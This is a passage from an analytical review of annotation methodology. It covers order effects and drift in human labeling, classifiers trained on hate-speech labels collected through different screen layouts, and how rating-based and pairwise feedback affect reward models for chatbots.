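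Much larger but observational evidence comes from Microsoft's search engine Bing. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) analyzed hundreds of thousands of quality scores for web pages that judges had received in random order. Scores rose by 0.013 points on a 100-point scale with each page judged, or about 0.65 points over 50 pages. Scores also became less varied, and judges spent less time on each page. The researchers suggest that a tired judge finds it easier to assume a page is adequate than to check.

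The Bing scores drifted up, while the tweet labels drifted down. Both would make sense if tired people fall back on the unremarkable answer, "good" for a web page and "not hateful" for a tweet. But the Bing scores rose during long daytime sessions and fell during long sessions at night, which a simple tendency toward "good" can't explain.

Thomas and colleagues also found assimilation. The second label in a session matched the first more often than expected by chance, and the excess disappeared some time after the tenth label. This fits the decline that Mathur and colleagues saw in the translation task.

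The direction of carry-over may depend on how many similar items come first. Thomas and colleagues describe an experiment by Scholer and colleagues in which judges first saw 20 documents of either high or low relevance to a search. Judges who started with the highly relevant documents scored the next 28 about 0.3 points lower on a four-point scale than judges who started with the less relevant ones. In the 2022 tweet experiment, a series of more hateful tweets likewise made later ones seem less hateful. A run of extreme items thus seems to produce contrast, while a single previous item often pulls the next score toward its own. The yes/no tasks are an exception to this pattern. An experiment that varied the length of the run would test the explanation better than this comparison across studies.

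Long runs can also cause mistakes when one label is rare. Qarout, Checco and Demartini (2016), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance and Order on Crowdsourced Relevance Judgments*, gave six groups of 20 workers 30 documents each. When only three of the documents were relevant and they came last, workers wrongly marked many of the others as relevant. Precision, the share of documents marked relevant that were relevant, was highest when the three came first. This is consistent with the gambler's fallacy, since people who keep answering no may start to expect a yes. Order had no significant effect when half of the documents were relevant. The experiment covered only one search topic, and the result barely passed the corrected significance threshold (p = 0.007 against 0.008).

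Earlier items can carry information about later ones, so random order isn't always the natural choice. *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (2019) compares emotion ratings of the same speech clips presented in random order and in their original sequence. Annotators agreed slightly more when the order was random, but those ratings aren't necessarily more accurate, because the preceding sentences may reveal what a speaker feels.

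### Standards that wander over days and weeks

An annotator's standards can change without making any label more common overall. Sanderson, Scholer and Turpin (2010), in *Relatively Relevant*, looked for pairs of nearly identical documents that the same person had judged for the same search. In one collection, pairs with matching labels were 165 documents apart on average, and pairs with conflicting labels were 248 apart. If carelessness alone caused the conflicts, the two averages would be equal. But documents that are close together may also be more alike, which would explain part of the difference.

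Longer projects add other possible causes. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three students label about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Runs of the same label also grew, from an average of 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9, which the researchers interpret as labeling on autopilot. But a random sequence with the final shares of positive, negative and neutral labels would have runs averaging 1.6, so the later runs are only slightly longer than expected by chance.

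Timing was the best predictor of agreement, which was 0.98 when all three students labeled a tweet within a minute of each other, 0.80 when they labeled it within an hour and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. The students' standards probably didn't drift enough within an hour to explain the drop from 0.98 to 0.80. They couldn't see each other's labels on the platform, but those working at the same time may have talked. Early batches also had the shortest gaps between labels, so the effects of timing, fatigue and approaching exams are hard to separate.

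Repeating items without telling annotators is a more direct test of drift, because a change in the label can't come from a change in the item. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) describes two annotators who labeled text from research papers in random order, with 80 items appearing twice. One annotator gave the same label both times for 61 of these items, and the other did for 67. Changes to and from the label "annoying" roughly balanced out, so there was no clear drift. In one group of items, one annotator's use of "annoying" rose from 5.6% in the first half of the project to 10.0% in the second. But the rate was flat within each half, and the annotator had labeled the halves on different days. A straight line fitted to all the labels would have made this jump look like gradual drift.

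## Classifiers trained on labels from different instruments

Kern and colleagues trained separate classifiers on the labels from each of the five conditions in their 2023 tweet experiment to test whether screen layout also affected the classifiers.

### Training and testing

The researchers set aside 750 of the 3,000 tweets for testing and trained on the other 2,250. They used the same split in every condition, so the five training sets differ only in the labels and in who gave them. Each set has 6,750 labels for offensive language and 6,750 for hate speech. They scored every model against the test labels from each condition and against a combined test set with all 15 labels for each tweet.

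The training and test data keep each tweet's three labels separate instead of merging them into a majority label. If two annotators call a tweet offensive and one doesn't, the tweet appears three times in the training data, twice labeled yes and once labeled no. The training loss for that tweet is −2 log p − log(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability, and it is smallest at p = 2/3. The predictions therefore estimate the share of annotators who would say yes. Keeping the test labels separate also limits the scores, because any yes-or-no prediction for this tweet contradicts at least one of its three labels. A balanced accuracy of 0.80 is therefore better here than it would be in a test with one agreed answer per tweet.

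The researchers mainly used versions of BERT, a 2018 language model with about 110 million parameters, which they trained further on the labeled tweets. For each condition and label, they ran the training ten times with different random seeds (numbers that control the chance elements of training) and averaged the scores. The appendix adds results for LSTMs, a smaller kind of network from 1997. BERT was a standard choice for detecting hate speech at the time, but both designs are now old.

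### Scores on the combined test set

| Training labels from | Offensive language, balanced accuracy | Hate speech, balanced accuracy | Offensive language, ROC-AUC | Hate speech, ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: both labels on one screen | 0.772 | 0.690 | 0.846 | 0.806 |
| B: hate speech, then offensive language, for each tweet | 0.792 | 0.704 | 0.866 | 0.803 |
| C: offensive language, then hate speech, for each tweet | 0.802 | 0.681 | 0.862 | 0.800 |
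| D: all tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 0.797 | 0.701 | 0.857 | 0.801 |
| E: all tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 0.794 | 0.696 | 0.863 | 0.794 |

The best and worst training conditions differ by 3.0 points of balanced accuracy for offensive language and 2.3 points for hate speech. The course slides *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) describe this as a gain of 2 percentage points just from changing the instrument. For offensive language, condition A accounts for nearly all of the difference, and the other conditions are within one point of each other.

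Kern and colleagues give no standard errors for these scores. If single models' scores had a standard deviation of 0.01 across seeds, the difference between two ten-model averages would have a standard error of about 0.0045. Condition A would then clearly score below the other four, but the order of those four would be mostly guesswork. This estimate covers only the randomness of training. Another 180 people using the same screen would have supplied different labels, and the published scores don't show how much that would change the results.

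For hate speech, the conditions rank differently on balanced accuracy and ROC-AUC. Models trained on condition B beat those trained on C by 2.3 points of balanced accuracy but by only 0.3 points of ROC-AUC. Models trained on A have the highest ROC-AUC and the second-lowest balanced accuracy. The models apparently rank tweets about equally well and differ mainly in which ones they flag.

The LSTM results are hard to use because their table seems to contain a mistake. The columns headed "balanced accuracy" repeat BERT's ROC-AUC scores to the third decimal. The columns headed "ROC-AUC" may contain the balanced accuracies, because for hate speech they rank the conditions almost exactly as BERT's balanced accuracy does, with C last. The scores in these columns range from 0.625 to 0.655 for hate speech and from 0.734 to 0.759 for offensive language, where condition D scores lowest and A second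 lowest. The clearest result for BERT therefore holds only partly for the LSTM, even though both models learned from the same labels.

### Where the cutoff falls

A classifier normally flags a tweet when the predicted probability is above 0.5, so a small change in probability can reverse a decision. The share of offensive labels was 51.6% in condition A and 58.8% in condition B. In log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), these shares are 0.064 and 0.356, a difference of 0.292. Suppose a model trained on condition A gives a tweet a probability of 0.45, or −0.201 in log-odds. If training on condition B instead raised the log-odds by 0.292, the probability would be 0.52 and the tweet would be flagged.

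If every tweet shifts by 0.29, all those between 0.43 and 0.50 cross the cutoff. Their order stays the same, and so does ROC-AUC.

The shift for a borderline tweet would probably be larger than this. The probability of an offensive label can hardly change for tweets that almost everyone or almost no one finds offensive, so it must change more for the others to change the overall share by 7.2 points. If labels of the same tweet correlate at 0.45, every tweet would have to shift by about 0.53 in log-odds, which would raise the borderline tweet's probability from 0.45 to 0.58.

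The number of flags can also vary for reasons unrelated to the label shares. Kern and colleagues held back a fifth of the training data and kept the version of each model with the highest plain accuracy on it. For a rare label, plain accuracy barely distinguishes a model that flags little from one that flags more. If 300 of 1,000 labels are hateful, a model that flags 150 and gets 100 right has an accuracy of 0.75 and a balanced accuracy of 0.63. A model that flags 250 and gets 150 right has the same accuracy but a balanced accuracy of 0.68.

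This might explain the gap between conditions B and C for hate speech better than the labels do. The shares of hate labels in B and C differ by only 1.4 points, and condition A, which had fewer hate labels than either, still produced higher balanced accuracy than C. Setting the models' cutoffs so that they all flag the same number of tweets would show how much of the gap remains.

### Training condition against test condition

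Kern and colleagues tested all 25 combinations of training and test condition for each label. Models did no better on test labels from their own training condition than on labels from the others. If they had learned an idea of hate speech specific to the layout used to collect their training labels, they should have predicted labels from that condition especially well.

The test condition, however, made a large difference and affected ROC-AUC more than the training condition did. Offensive language was harder than average to predict when the test labels came from condition A, and harder when they came from D than from E. For hate speech, scores were highest on test labels from condition A.

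Random mistakes by annotators would affect test scores more than training. A model that learns from thousands of labels can average out many mistakes, but a wrong test label makes a correct prediction count as an error. Suppose a model classifies 90% of tweets correctly. If 10% of the test labels are wrong at random, its measured accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If 15% are wrong, it is 0.78.

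According to the 2026 slides, condition D underperforms on offensive language and condition E on hate speech. For D, this is true when its labels serve as test data, but as training data they gave BERT its second-best balanced accuracy for offensive language. Annotators in D labeled offensive language on a second pass, so fatigue could explain the weak test results. But the hate speech labels in E also came from a second pass, and Kern and colleagues saw no similar drop when they tested on those. As training data, E's labels did produce the lowest ROC-AUC for hate speech, by 0.6 points.

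The missing home advantage is weaker evidence than it seems, because differences in overall model quality or test set difficulty can hide one. Suppose model 1 scores 0.78 on test labels from its own condition and 0.80 on those from condition 2, while model 2 scores 0.79 on condition 1 and 0.83 on its own. Model 1's home score is the lowest of the four, but the two home scores average 0.805 and the two away scores 0.795, a home advantage of 0.01. Finding such an advantage in the full grid would require subtracting the average for each training condition and each test condition before looking at the home scores.

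### The lack of a neutral test set

It is hard to say which instrument produces the best classifier because scores depend on the test labels. Condition A's hate labels gave the highest scores, but they aren't necessarily the most accurate. Annotators in that condition used the hate label least, perhaps only for blatant tweets, which are easy for a model to recognize. If a company wants to catch subtle hate speech, its classifier would get a misleadingly high score on a test set where most of that speech is labeled harmless.

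A test set that combines all five conditions isn't neutral either, because four of them asked a separate yes/no question about each label, so about 80% of the test labels come from that format. Models trained on condition A were therefore tested mostly on labels from a format absent from their training data. If the experiment had used four one-screen layouts and one two-screen layout, the mix would have favored one-screen labels instead. However, Kern and colleagues write that models trained on condition A did worst at offensive language "across all test sets". If that includes condition A's own test labels, the mix can't fully explain these models' poor performance.

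Davidson and colleagues collected labels for these tweets in 2017 with an instrument that treated hate speech and offensive language as mutually exclusive. Kern and colleagues found this too restrictive and saw no reason to think the older labels were more correct than their own. Testing classifiers against the older labels would favor any layout that pushes annotators to choose between the two categories.

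The researchers recommend varying the instrument when collecting test labels, so that no single design determines the score. Someone still has to choose the designs and their proportions. Tasks with known answers avoid this problem, and the researchers call for experiments on them. For hate speech, a developer could start from the classifier's purpose, such as predicting which posts a panel of moderators would remove after discussing them. The panel's decisions would be the test labels, and the developer would compare classifiers trained on labels from different, cheaper instruments. The instrument that produced the most accurate classifier would be the best for that purpose, though not necessarily for another.

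### How much the predictions differ

Models with similar scores can still classify the same tweets differently, so Kern and colleagues also compared the models' predictions for the test tweets. For offensive language, models trained on conditions B to E agreed closely with one another (alphas of 0.86 to 0.90) but less with models trained on condition A (0.68 to 0.75). For hate speech, all the alphas were between 0.75 and 0.84.

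For offensive language, the predictions of models trained on labels from conditions B to E differed from each other on roughly 5% to 7% of test tweets, and from those of models trained on condition A on roughly 12% to 16%. These estimates assume that the models, like the annotators, labeled about 56% of tweets offensive. For hate speech, predictions differed on roughly 5% to 10% of tweets, assuming that the models flagged between a fifth and a third of them. The models' predictions were more alike than the majority labels from the same conditions, especially for hate speech, so training evidently removed much of the disagreement between annotators.

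Training also adds disagreement. The tweet experiment has no baseline for this, because the paper doesn't report how often two models trained on the same labels with different seeds disagreed. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) measured it for two classifiers of toxic text in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*. They retrained one 40 times and the other 20 times, changing only the seed, and discarded the runs that were clearly less accurate. Two versions of the first classifier disagreed on 8.3% of texts on average, and two versions of the second on 6.9%. Disagreement tended to be higher on texts that had divided human annotators. Such texts are common in the tweet experiment because its researchers selected for them.

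By that standard, much of the disagreement between conditions could be training noise. Only the offensive-language gap between condition A and the other conditions is clearly larger than the differences that changing only the random seed produced in those classifiers.

Changing the random seed can change a model's individual predictions even when its accuracy stays stable. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, trained a larger relative of BERT with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On one set of yes/no questions, accuracy stayed close to 85%, yet pairs of models gave different answers to 5% of the questions. On a small test of causal reasoning, they differed on 32%. Predictions were usually more consistent on tasks with more training data (a correlation of 0.41), so they may be less consistent with a training set as small as 2,250 tweets.

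The comparison also depends on how Kern and colleagues combined the ten models for each condition before calculating alpha, which they don't explain. A majority vote of ten models would remove most of the noise from seeds, so even a 6% disagreement might then reflect the labels.

A difference between models trained on labels from different conditions still might not reflect the layout, since each condition also had different annotators. The public data, *Tweet Annotation Sensitivity Experiment 2*, would allow a fairer comparison. Three annotators per condition labeled each batch of tweets, so a researcher could build three training sets per condition, each with one annotator's labels for every batch, and train 15 models across the five conditions. If the layout matters, models from the same condition should agree more than models from different conditions. Shuffling the condition names among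 the 15 models would show how large a gap in agreement arises by chance. With BERT this would be quick, since training took about 15 minutes per condition.

### A newer model and simulated annotators

No published study seems to have repeated the five-condition comparison with a newer classifier. Reiter and colleagues used recent AI models to label the tweets but didn't train classifiers on those labels. In *Bringing Survey Methodology to Machine Learning*, Eckman, Kern and colleagues list repeating the comparison with images among their next steps.

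The closest thing to a replication is a simulation in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which used the same tweets and RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT. The researchers pooled 12 of the 15 labels for each tweet, regardless of condition, and calculated the share that were yes. They then simulated a population in which half of the people had a probability of saying yes that was below this share by a fixed amount between 5 and 30 percentage points, and the other half had a probability above it by the same amount. One training set drew equally on both halves. Two others had two or three times as many labels from the half less likely to say yes.

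For offensive language, the unbalanced training sets hardly changed F1 compared with the balanced one, but they moved the predicted probabilities further from the population's actual shares, and the error grew with the size of the shift. The results for hate speech were unstable, perhaps because yes labels were rare.

A screen that makes people reluctant to tick a box would distort labels in a similar way. If the shift is 20 points and there are two reluctant annotators for each of the others, the average probability of a yes falls by about 20/3 = 6.7 points, close to the real gap between conditions A and B. A developer who checked only F1 could miss this distortion. The 2023 experiment didn't measure how well predicted probabilities matched the share of annotators who said yes, so its differences of two or three points in balanced accuracy may understate the effect on the probabilities.

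However, the simulation applies nearly the same shift to every tweet, so a model can learn the shift easily. A real instrument may affect some kinds of tweet much more than others. The simulation's test is also neutral only because the researchers invented the population and so knew its views.

### Noise or a different concept

Kern and colleagues offer two interpretations of their results. If each tweet has one correct label, the differences between conditions are noise. If labels from different screens are equally valid, the person who designs the screen changes what the model learns. They call this "researcher-induced concept drift", after the term for a change over time in the relationship between inputs and labels.

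More data should reduce the effect of random noise on a model, but not the effect of a changed concept. The researchers measured performance as they added training data 1% at a time. The conditions hardly differed for offensive language. For hate speech, models trained on condition E needed more data to reach acceptable performance, but had middling balanced accuracy when trained on all the data. Noisy labels would produce this pattern, and condition E's hate speech labels agreed least with those from other conditions. This evidence is weak, however, because the researchers trained only one model for each amount of data. Each larger training set also contained the smaller ones, so a few odd labels in an early batch could affect many points on the curve.

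The training condition had little effect, and models had no advantage in predicting labels from the condition they were trained on. These results also suggest noise, but random mistakes alone can't explain the labels from condition A. If annotators mislabeled offensive and inoffensive items at the same rate, the share of offensive labels would move toward 50%. To lower it from 58.8% to 51.6%, they would have to get 41% of labels wrong, and no model could then have predicted condition A's labels nearly as well as those from the other conditions.

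The mistakes would have to follow a pattern to change the concept a model learns. Annotators in condition A might have skipped the offensive box for 12% of the offensive tweets. If they did so at random, a model would learn lower probabilities for all tweets but rank them in the same order. If they skipped it mainly after ticking "hate speech", the model would learn that slurs make a tweet less likely to be offensive. In that case, each skipped box would still be an error, but together the errors would change the concept, so the two readings are compatible.

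This explanation fits the low ROC-AUC of the offensive-language models trained on condition A, and their disagreement with the other models. If it is right, the models trained on A should also do relatively well on condition A's own test labels, but nothing in the published results suggests that they did. A more direct check would compare the models trained on A and B on tweets that most annotators called hateful. The models trained on A should give those tweets unusually low probabilities of being offensive.

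Neither check shows whether annotators meant the labels they chose. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical model that separates mistakes from differences in interpretation, and applies it to 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had decided whether one sentence in each pair follows from the other and explained each decision. Two months later, they judged all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. An annotator who rejected their own earlier label had probably made a mistake. If they still accepted a label that the others disagreed with, they probably interpreted the sentences differently.

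Their model has no term for the instrument, but researchers could use the same procedure to compare screen layouts. They could show annotators from condition A some of the tweets they labeled, along with their own and others' labels, and ask whether each label makes sense. If annotators reject their own "not offensive" labels on hateful tweets, the one-screen layout led them into mistakes. If they stand by those labels, they had a narrower idea of offensive language than annotators who answered separate questions. The follow-up is also an annotation instrument, so it would need careful wording.

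## Ratings against pairwise choices, and the reward models trained on each

Annotators can judge chatbot responses by rating each one alone, for example from 1 to 7, or by making pairwise choices, where they see two responses and say which is better. Ratings imply choices, since a response rated 5 should beat one rated 4. If the format makes no difference, these implied choices should match annotators' direct choices, apart from ordinary noise. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested whether they match, then trained reward models on each kind of feedback.

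### The same responses in two formats

The researchers collected about 5,200 instructions and had Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot model, write five responses to each. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, rated 24,600 responses from 1 to 7. In separate requests, it compared 46,500 pairs of responses to the same instruction.

Workers on Mechanical Turk judged 500 of these pairs. Thirteen people rated the 1,000 responses one at a time, and 13 others compared the pairs. Each response and each pair got four judgments. People comparing pairs could answer "Equally Good/Bad", but the on-screen instructions were to use that answer sparingly. For the main analysis, the researchers averaged three people's ratings of each response and rounded to a whole number. For the direct comparisons, they took the majority vote of three people.

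The two formats disagreed on 59.4% of the human comparisons and 58% of the GPT-3.5 ones. (These figures come from the paper's tables. Its introduction swaps them.)

| Judge | Better by ratings | Choice: equal | Choice: response 1 | Choice: response 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% | 40.8% |
| Humans | Response 1 | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% | 29.1% |
| Humans | Response 2 | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% | 30.0% |
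| GPT-3.5 | Equal | 27.7% | 14.7% | 15.0% | 57.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | Response 1 | 9.7% | 7.4% | 4.5% | 21.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | Response 2 | 9.7% | 4.4% | 6.9% | 21.0% |

One of the human disagreements concerns an instruction to write a fill-in-the-blank question with the word "peeling". The question had to have 15 to 30 words and mention PersonX and PersonY once each, with PersonX as the answer. Neither response contained a blank. Response 1 was a question about which of the two was better at peeling oranges. Response 2 was a long story about them sharing the juice, followed by a question about who was peeling the orange and the answer to it.

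Three people rated response 1 at 4, 4 and 5, and three rated response 2 at 2, 1 and 2, so response 1 did clearly better on ratings. But two of the three people who saw both responses together chose response 2, and one of them found response 1 "kind of boring in comparison". The raters mostly listed the rules that each response broke. A person comparing two responses that both break the rules may look for something else to separate them. This is a plausible effect of the format, but one changed vote would have reversed the majority.

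### Ties and noise

In most of the disagreements, one format produced a tie and the other didn't. That happened in 45.0% of all human comparisons, while the formats produced opposite preferences in 14.2%. For GPT-3.5, the figures are 49.1% and 8.9%.

The method created many of these ties. Ratings of 4, 5 and 5 average 4.67, and ratings of 5, 5 and 6 average 5.33. Both round to 5, so the two responses tie. GPT-3.5's prompt for comparing pairs didn't offer a tie. The researchers asked about each pair twice, swapping the order of the responses, and recorded "equal" if the preference changed. So for the 47.1% of pairs labeled "equal", GPT-3.5's answer depended on the order, which isn't the same as rating the responses equally.

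People also disagree when they use the same format. Bansal and colleagues found 62.7% agreement between the majority choice of three people and the choice of a fourth, giving a full point for a match and half a point if only one side said "equal". The same scoring rule applied to the table above gives 40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1% agreement between human ratings and human choices. By this measure, the ratings matched the majority choice about as well as another person's choice did.

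This doesn't prove that the format had no effect. The average of three people's ratings is less noisy than one person's choice, so without a format effect, the average should have agreed with the majority somewhat more often than the single choice did. The four judgments per pair allow a fairer comparison between how well two people's choices match the other two people's choices and how well they match two people's ratings.

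These agreement rates are also all low. If the human choices in the table were unrelated to the ratings, the scoring rule would still produce about 56% agreement. With so much noise, a moderate format effect would be hard to detect.

In a further test, annotators rated two responses shown together, still from 1 to 7. The order implied by these ratings disagreed with the order implied by separate ratings in 58% of 500 comparisons, about as often as direct choices did. This suggests that the disagreement comes from either noise or the presence of the second response. Bansal and colleagues think people attend to different qualities when they see two responses at once. To rule out noise, they would have needed to collect separate ratings twice and check how often the two sets disagreed.

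### Two losses and best-of-64 selection

A reward model needs a different training loss for each format. For ratings, the researchers used the squared error

loss = (σ(f(x, y)) − a)²

where f(x, y) is the model's score for response y to instruction x, and a is the rating rescaled to between 0 and 1. If 1 becomes 0 and 7 becomes 1, a rating of 5 becomes 0.67, and the loss is zero when the score is 0.69. For choices they used the usual logistic loss, −log σ(g(x, chosen) − g(x, rejected)), where g is the score from the second reward model. This loss can't use ties, so the researchers dropped them, which removed nearly half of GPT-3.5's comparisons. The rating loss uses every response. From two responses rated 6, the first model learns that both are good, while the second learns nothing from a tie between them.

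The researchers then used each reward model for best-of-n selection. Alpaca generated 64 responses to each of 553 new instructions, the reward model scored all 64, and the system returned the highest-scoring one. Both systems used the same Alpaca model, so any difference between them comes from the reward models.

Judges compared each returned response with one from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, by choosing between them or by rating both. A tie counted as half a win. When humans chose, a random Alpaca response had a win rate of 33.9%. The rating-trained system reached 39.2%, a gain of 5.3 points, and the pairwise-trained system reached 45.1%, a gain of 11.2 points. When humans gave ratings, the gains were 5.0 points for the rating-trained system and 4.3 points for the pairwise-trained system.

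### Does evaluation favor the training format?

Bansal and colleagues conclude that evaluation in one format favors the system trained on that format. They ran several variations of the experiment with GPT-3.5 as the judge. The table shows the win rate of the rating-trained system minus that of the pairwise-trained system, in percentage points.

| Experiment | Judge | Evaluation by choices | Evaluation by ratings |
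|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | Humans | −5.9 | +0.7 |
| Smaller reward models | GPT-3.5 | −3.4 | +5.7 |
| Smaller reward models, both with the logistic loss | GPT-3.5 | −2.3 | +4.0 |
| Alpaca trained further on the selected responses | GPT-3.5 | −1.3 | +1.0 |

Every difference is in the direction the conclusion predicts, but several are tiny. With 553 instructions, each difference has a standard error of up to 3 points, though ties and the shared instructions would make it somewhat smaller. The human ratings therefore show no detectable preference for the rating-trained system, and the difference in the last row could easily be due to chance. The second and third rows also aren't independent, because they use the same pairwise-trained system.

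The home advantage, averaged over the two evaluation formats, is 3.3 points with human judges and 4.6 with GPT-3.5 and the smaller reward models. Its standard error is at most about 2 points, so the evidence is suggestive with humans and a little stronger with GPT-3.5. The classifiers in the 2023 tweet experiment had no such advantage on labels collected with the same screen as their training labels.

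For the third row, the researchers converted the ratings into choices and trained both reward models with the logistic loss. The pattern remained, so the different losses can't fully explain it.

The researchers trained all of these reward models on GPT-3.5's feedback because they had too few human labels. A system that picks responses GPT-3.5 would rate highly should do well when GPT-3.5 rates them, so its advantage in that test is not surprising. The human results avoid this problem, but they can't show what reward models would learn from human ratings and human choices.

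The pairwise-trained system may also have had better data. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 about each pair twice and dropped pairs with unstable answers, but did nothing similar for the ratings. They spent $600 on the comparisons and $150 on the ratings. A developer with a fixed budget would want to know how the formats compare at equal cost.

### Which format gives more consistent answers

Earlier work on words suggests that comparisons are less noisy than ratings. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, collected judgments of how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases are. In one format, workers rated each term from −4 to 4. In the other, called best-worst scaling, they saw four terms and picked the most positive and the most negative. Those two picks settle five of the six possible comparisons among the four terms, leaving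 only the order of the middle two unknown. A term's score in this format is the percentage of times workers picked it as most positive minus the percentage of times they picked it as most negative.

The researchers repeatedly split the annotations for each format into random halves, scored the terms using each half, and correlated the two rankings. The average correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst scaling also reached 0.95 with only 30% as many annotations. The reduction in work was smaller than that figure suggests, because each best-worst annotation involves reading four terms and giving two answers. Best-worst scaling required about 6 answers per term, compared with 10 for ratings, but slightly more reading.

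The formats differed most on positive phrases with a negation, such as "nothing wrong", where the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings. There were only 83 such phrases, and correlations tend to be low among terms with similar scores, but both formats were used to score the same phrases.

Individual workers also changed 37% of their ratings when they rated the same term twice, minutes to days apart. Kiritchenko and Mohammad didn't report the equivalent figure for best-worst scaling or train a model on either set of scores.

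In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts used both formats to judge 150 Chinese paintings on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. Each expert rated 50 paintings from 1 to 5 and compared 612 pairs of them on each quality. The experts' rankings agreed more when they came from comparisons (0.795) than from ratings (0.697), on a scale where 1 means identical rankings.

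Each expert judged each painting in about 24 comparisons but rated it only once, so the comparisons drew on far more judgments. Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage of comparisons remained when they equalized the number of judgments. They also say that the 2023 disagreement between ratings and choices came from the same annotators, but in that study only GPT-3.5 used both formats, and the human ratings and choices came from different people.

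More consistent labels should help a reward model, though consistency isn't accuracy. People who all prefer the longer of two responses would agree perfectly.

### Reward models trained on human answers

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the 2023 comparison with reward models trained on human ratings and human choices. The closest comparison is in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), where three to five annotators judged each pair of chatbot responses. They first rated both responses on five-point scales for helpfulness and other qualities, then said which response was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They couldn't call the responses equally good.

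The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B on each kind of label and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of responses in which one is known to be better. A reward model is right about a pair when it scores the better response higher.

| Training labels | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Choices, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
| Choices, with strength as a required margin | 91.5 |
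| Choices, with strength as a weight | 92.7 |

The best models for the two formats differ by 0.3 points, which is well within chance. RewardBench is a pairwise test, so if models did better when tested in the format they were trained on, the pairwise-trained models should have come out ahead, but none of them beat the rating-trained one. This doesn't confirm the 2023 result, but it doesn't fully refute it either, because the researchers didn't also evaluate the models with ratings.

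The design may have hidden an effect of format, because annotators chose between two responses right after rating them, and many probably chose whichever they had just rated higher. The choices correlated at 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness ratings. In the 2023 study, human raters never compared the pairs, so nothing pushed the ratings and choices to agree. Wang and colleagues also removed outlying choices and dropped pairs on which annotators disagreed strongly or had no clear preference on average.

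Pairwise choices added some information that the ratings lacked. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still had a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. A model trained first on the ratings and then on the weighted choices scored 93.7, higher than a model trained on either alone.

In an earlier experiment with simulated robots, *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023), 20 people watched clips of one or two seconds. In random order, they spent half an hour rating single clips as good or bad and half an hour choosing the better of two clips. The researchers trained a separate reward model on each person's answers in each format and used it to train the robot. For two of the three tasks, they could then measure performance independently of either format, using a formula built into the simulator that was based, for example, on how fast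 the robot moved.

Robots trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on choices, or better. One reason may be speed, since each person had the same time for both formats and people gave 14.0 ratings a minute but only 8.7 choices. Only seven people took part in each of the two measurable tasks, and one person's ratings produced a very poor robot, so the experiment can't settle which format is better. A two-second clip is also much easier to rate than a chatbot's answer. Still, the experiment doesn't support a general advantage for pairwise choices.

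### Asking how much better

Wang and colleagues found that pairwise choices were as useful as ratings only when training used how strongly annotators preferred the chosen response. A weighted loss does this by multiplying the logistic loss by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". A margin loss instead requires the chosen response to score 1, 2 or 3 points higher than the other, and it brought no gain on average.

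Both methods assume fixed distances between the answer options. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead learns the distances from human labels in the same dataset and its successor. The model might learn, for example, that annotators usually say "slightly better" when the score gap is between 0.3 and 1.1. With a small Llama model, this method made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for the plain logistic loss.

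The gain over other ways of using strength is less certain. The researchers tried three base models on two datasets, and their best method had the highest average RewardBench score in three of the six combinations. They also report that when a model scored the wrong response higher, the gap between the two scores shrank by 87%. But reward scores have no fixed unit, and the new method limits how large its scores can grow, so this comparison doesn't mean much unless each gap is divided by that model's typical score difference.

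In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) used money to measure how strongly people prefer one response to another. Five annotators said how much they would hypothetically pay to get the better response instead of the worse one, for about 25,000 pairs. The researchers then fine-tuned one chatbot on these amounts and another on the choices alone, both without a separate reward model. On new pairs, the two chatbots were about equally likely to favor the response that people preferred (51.6% with amounts, 51.1% without). Weighting each pair by the stated amount raised the figures to 56.7% and 52.8%.

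Here too, the measure favors the training format, since the chatbot trained on amounts wins when amounts determine the score. Whitfill and Slocum also ran a more neutral test. Annotators judged two models that differed on only three prompts, then said which model they preferred overall. An algorithm using their amounts picked the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for one using only their choices. This shows that the amounts contain useful information about those three prompts, but not that a chatbot trained on amounts will be better on other prompts.

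None of these comparisons tests whether asking how strongly people prefer a response changes which one they choose. Testing this would require random assignment to a screen with or without the strength question. But a strength question can help identify unreliable choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days, on a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. They favored the same response both times in 68% of cases. "Slightly better" answers were so inconsistent that the researchers used only "much better" answers to test their models.

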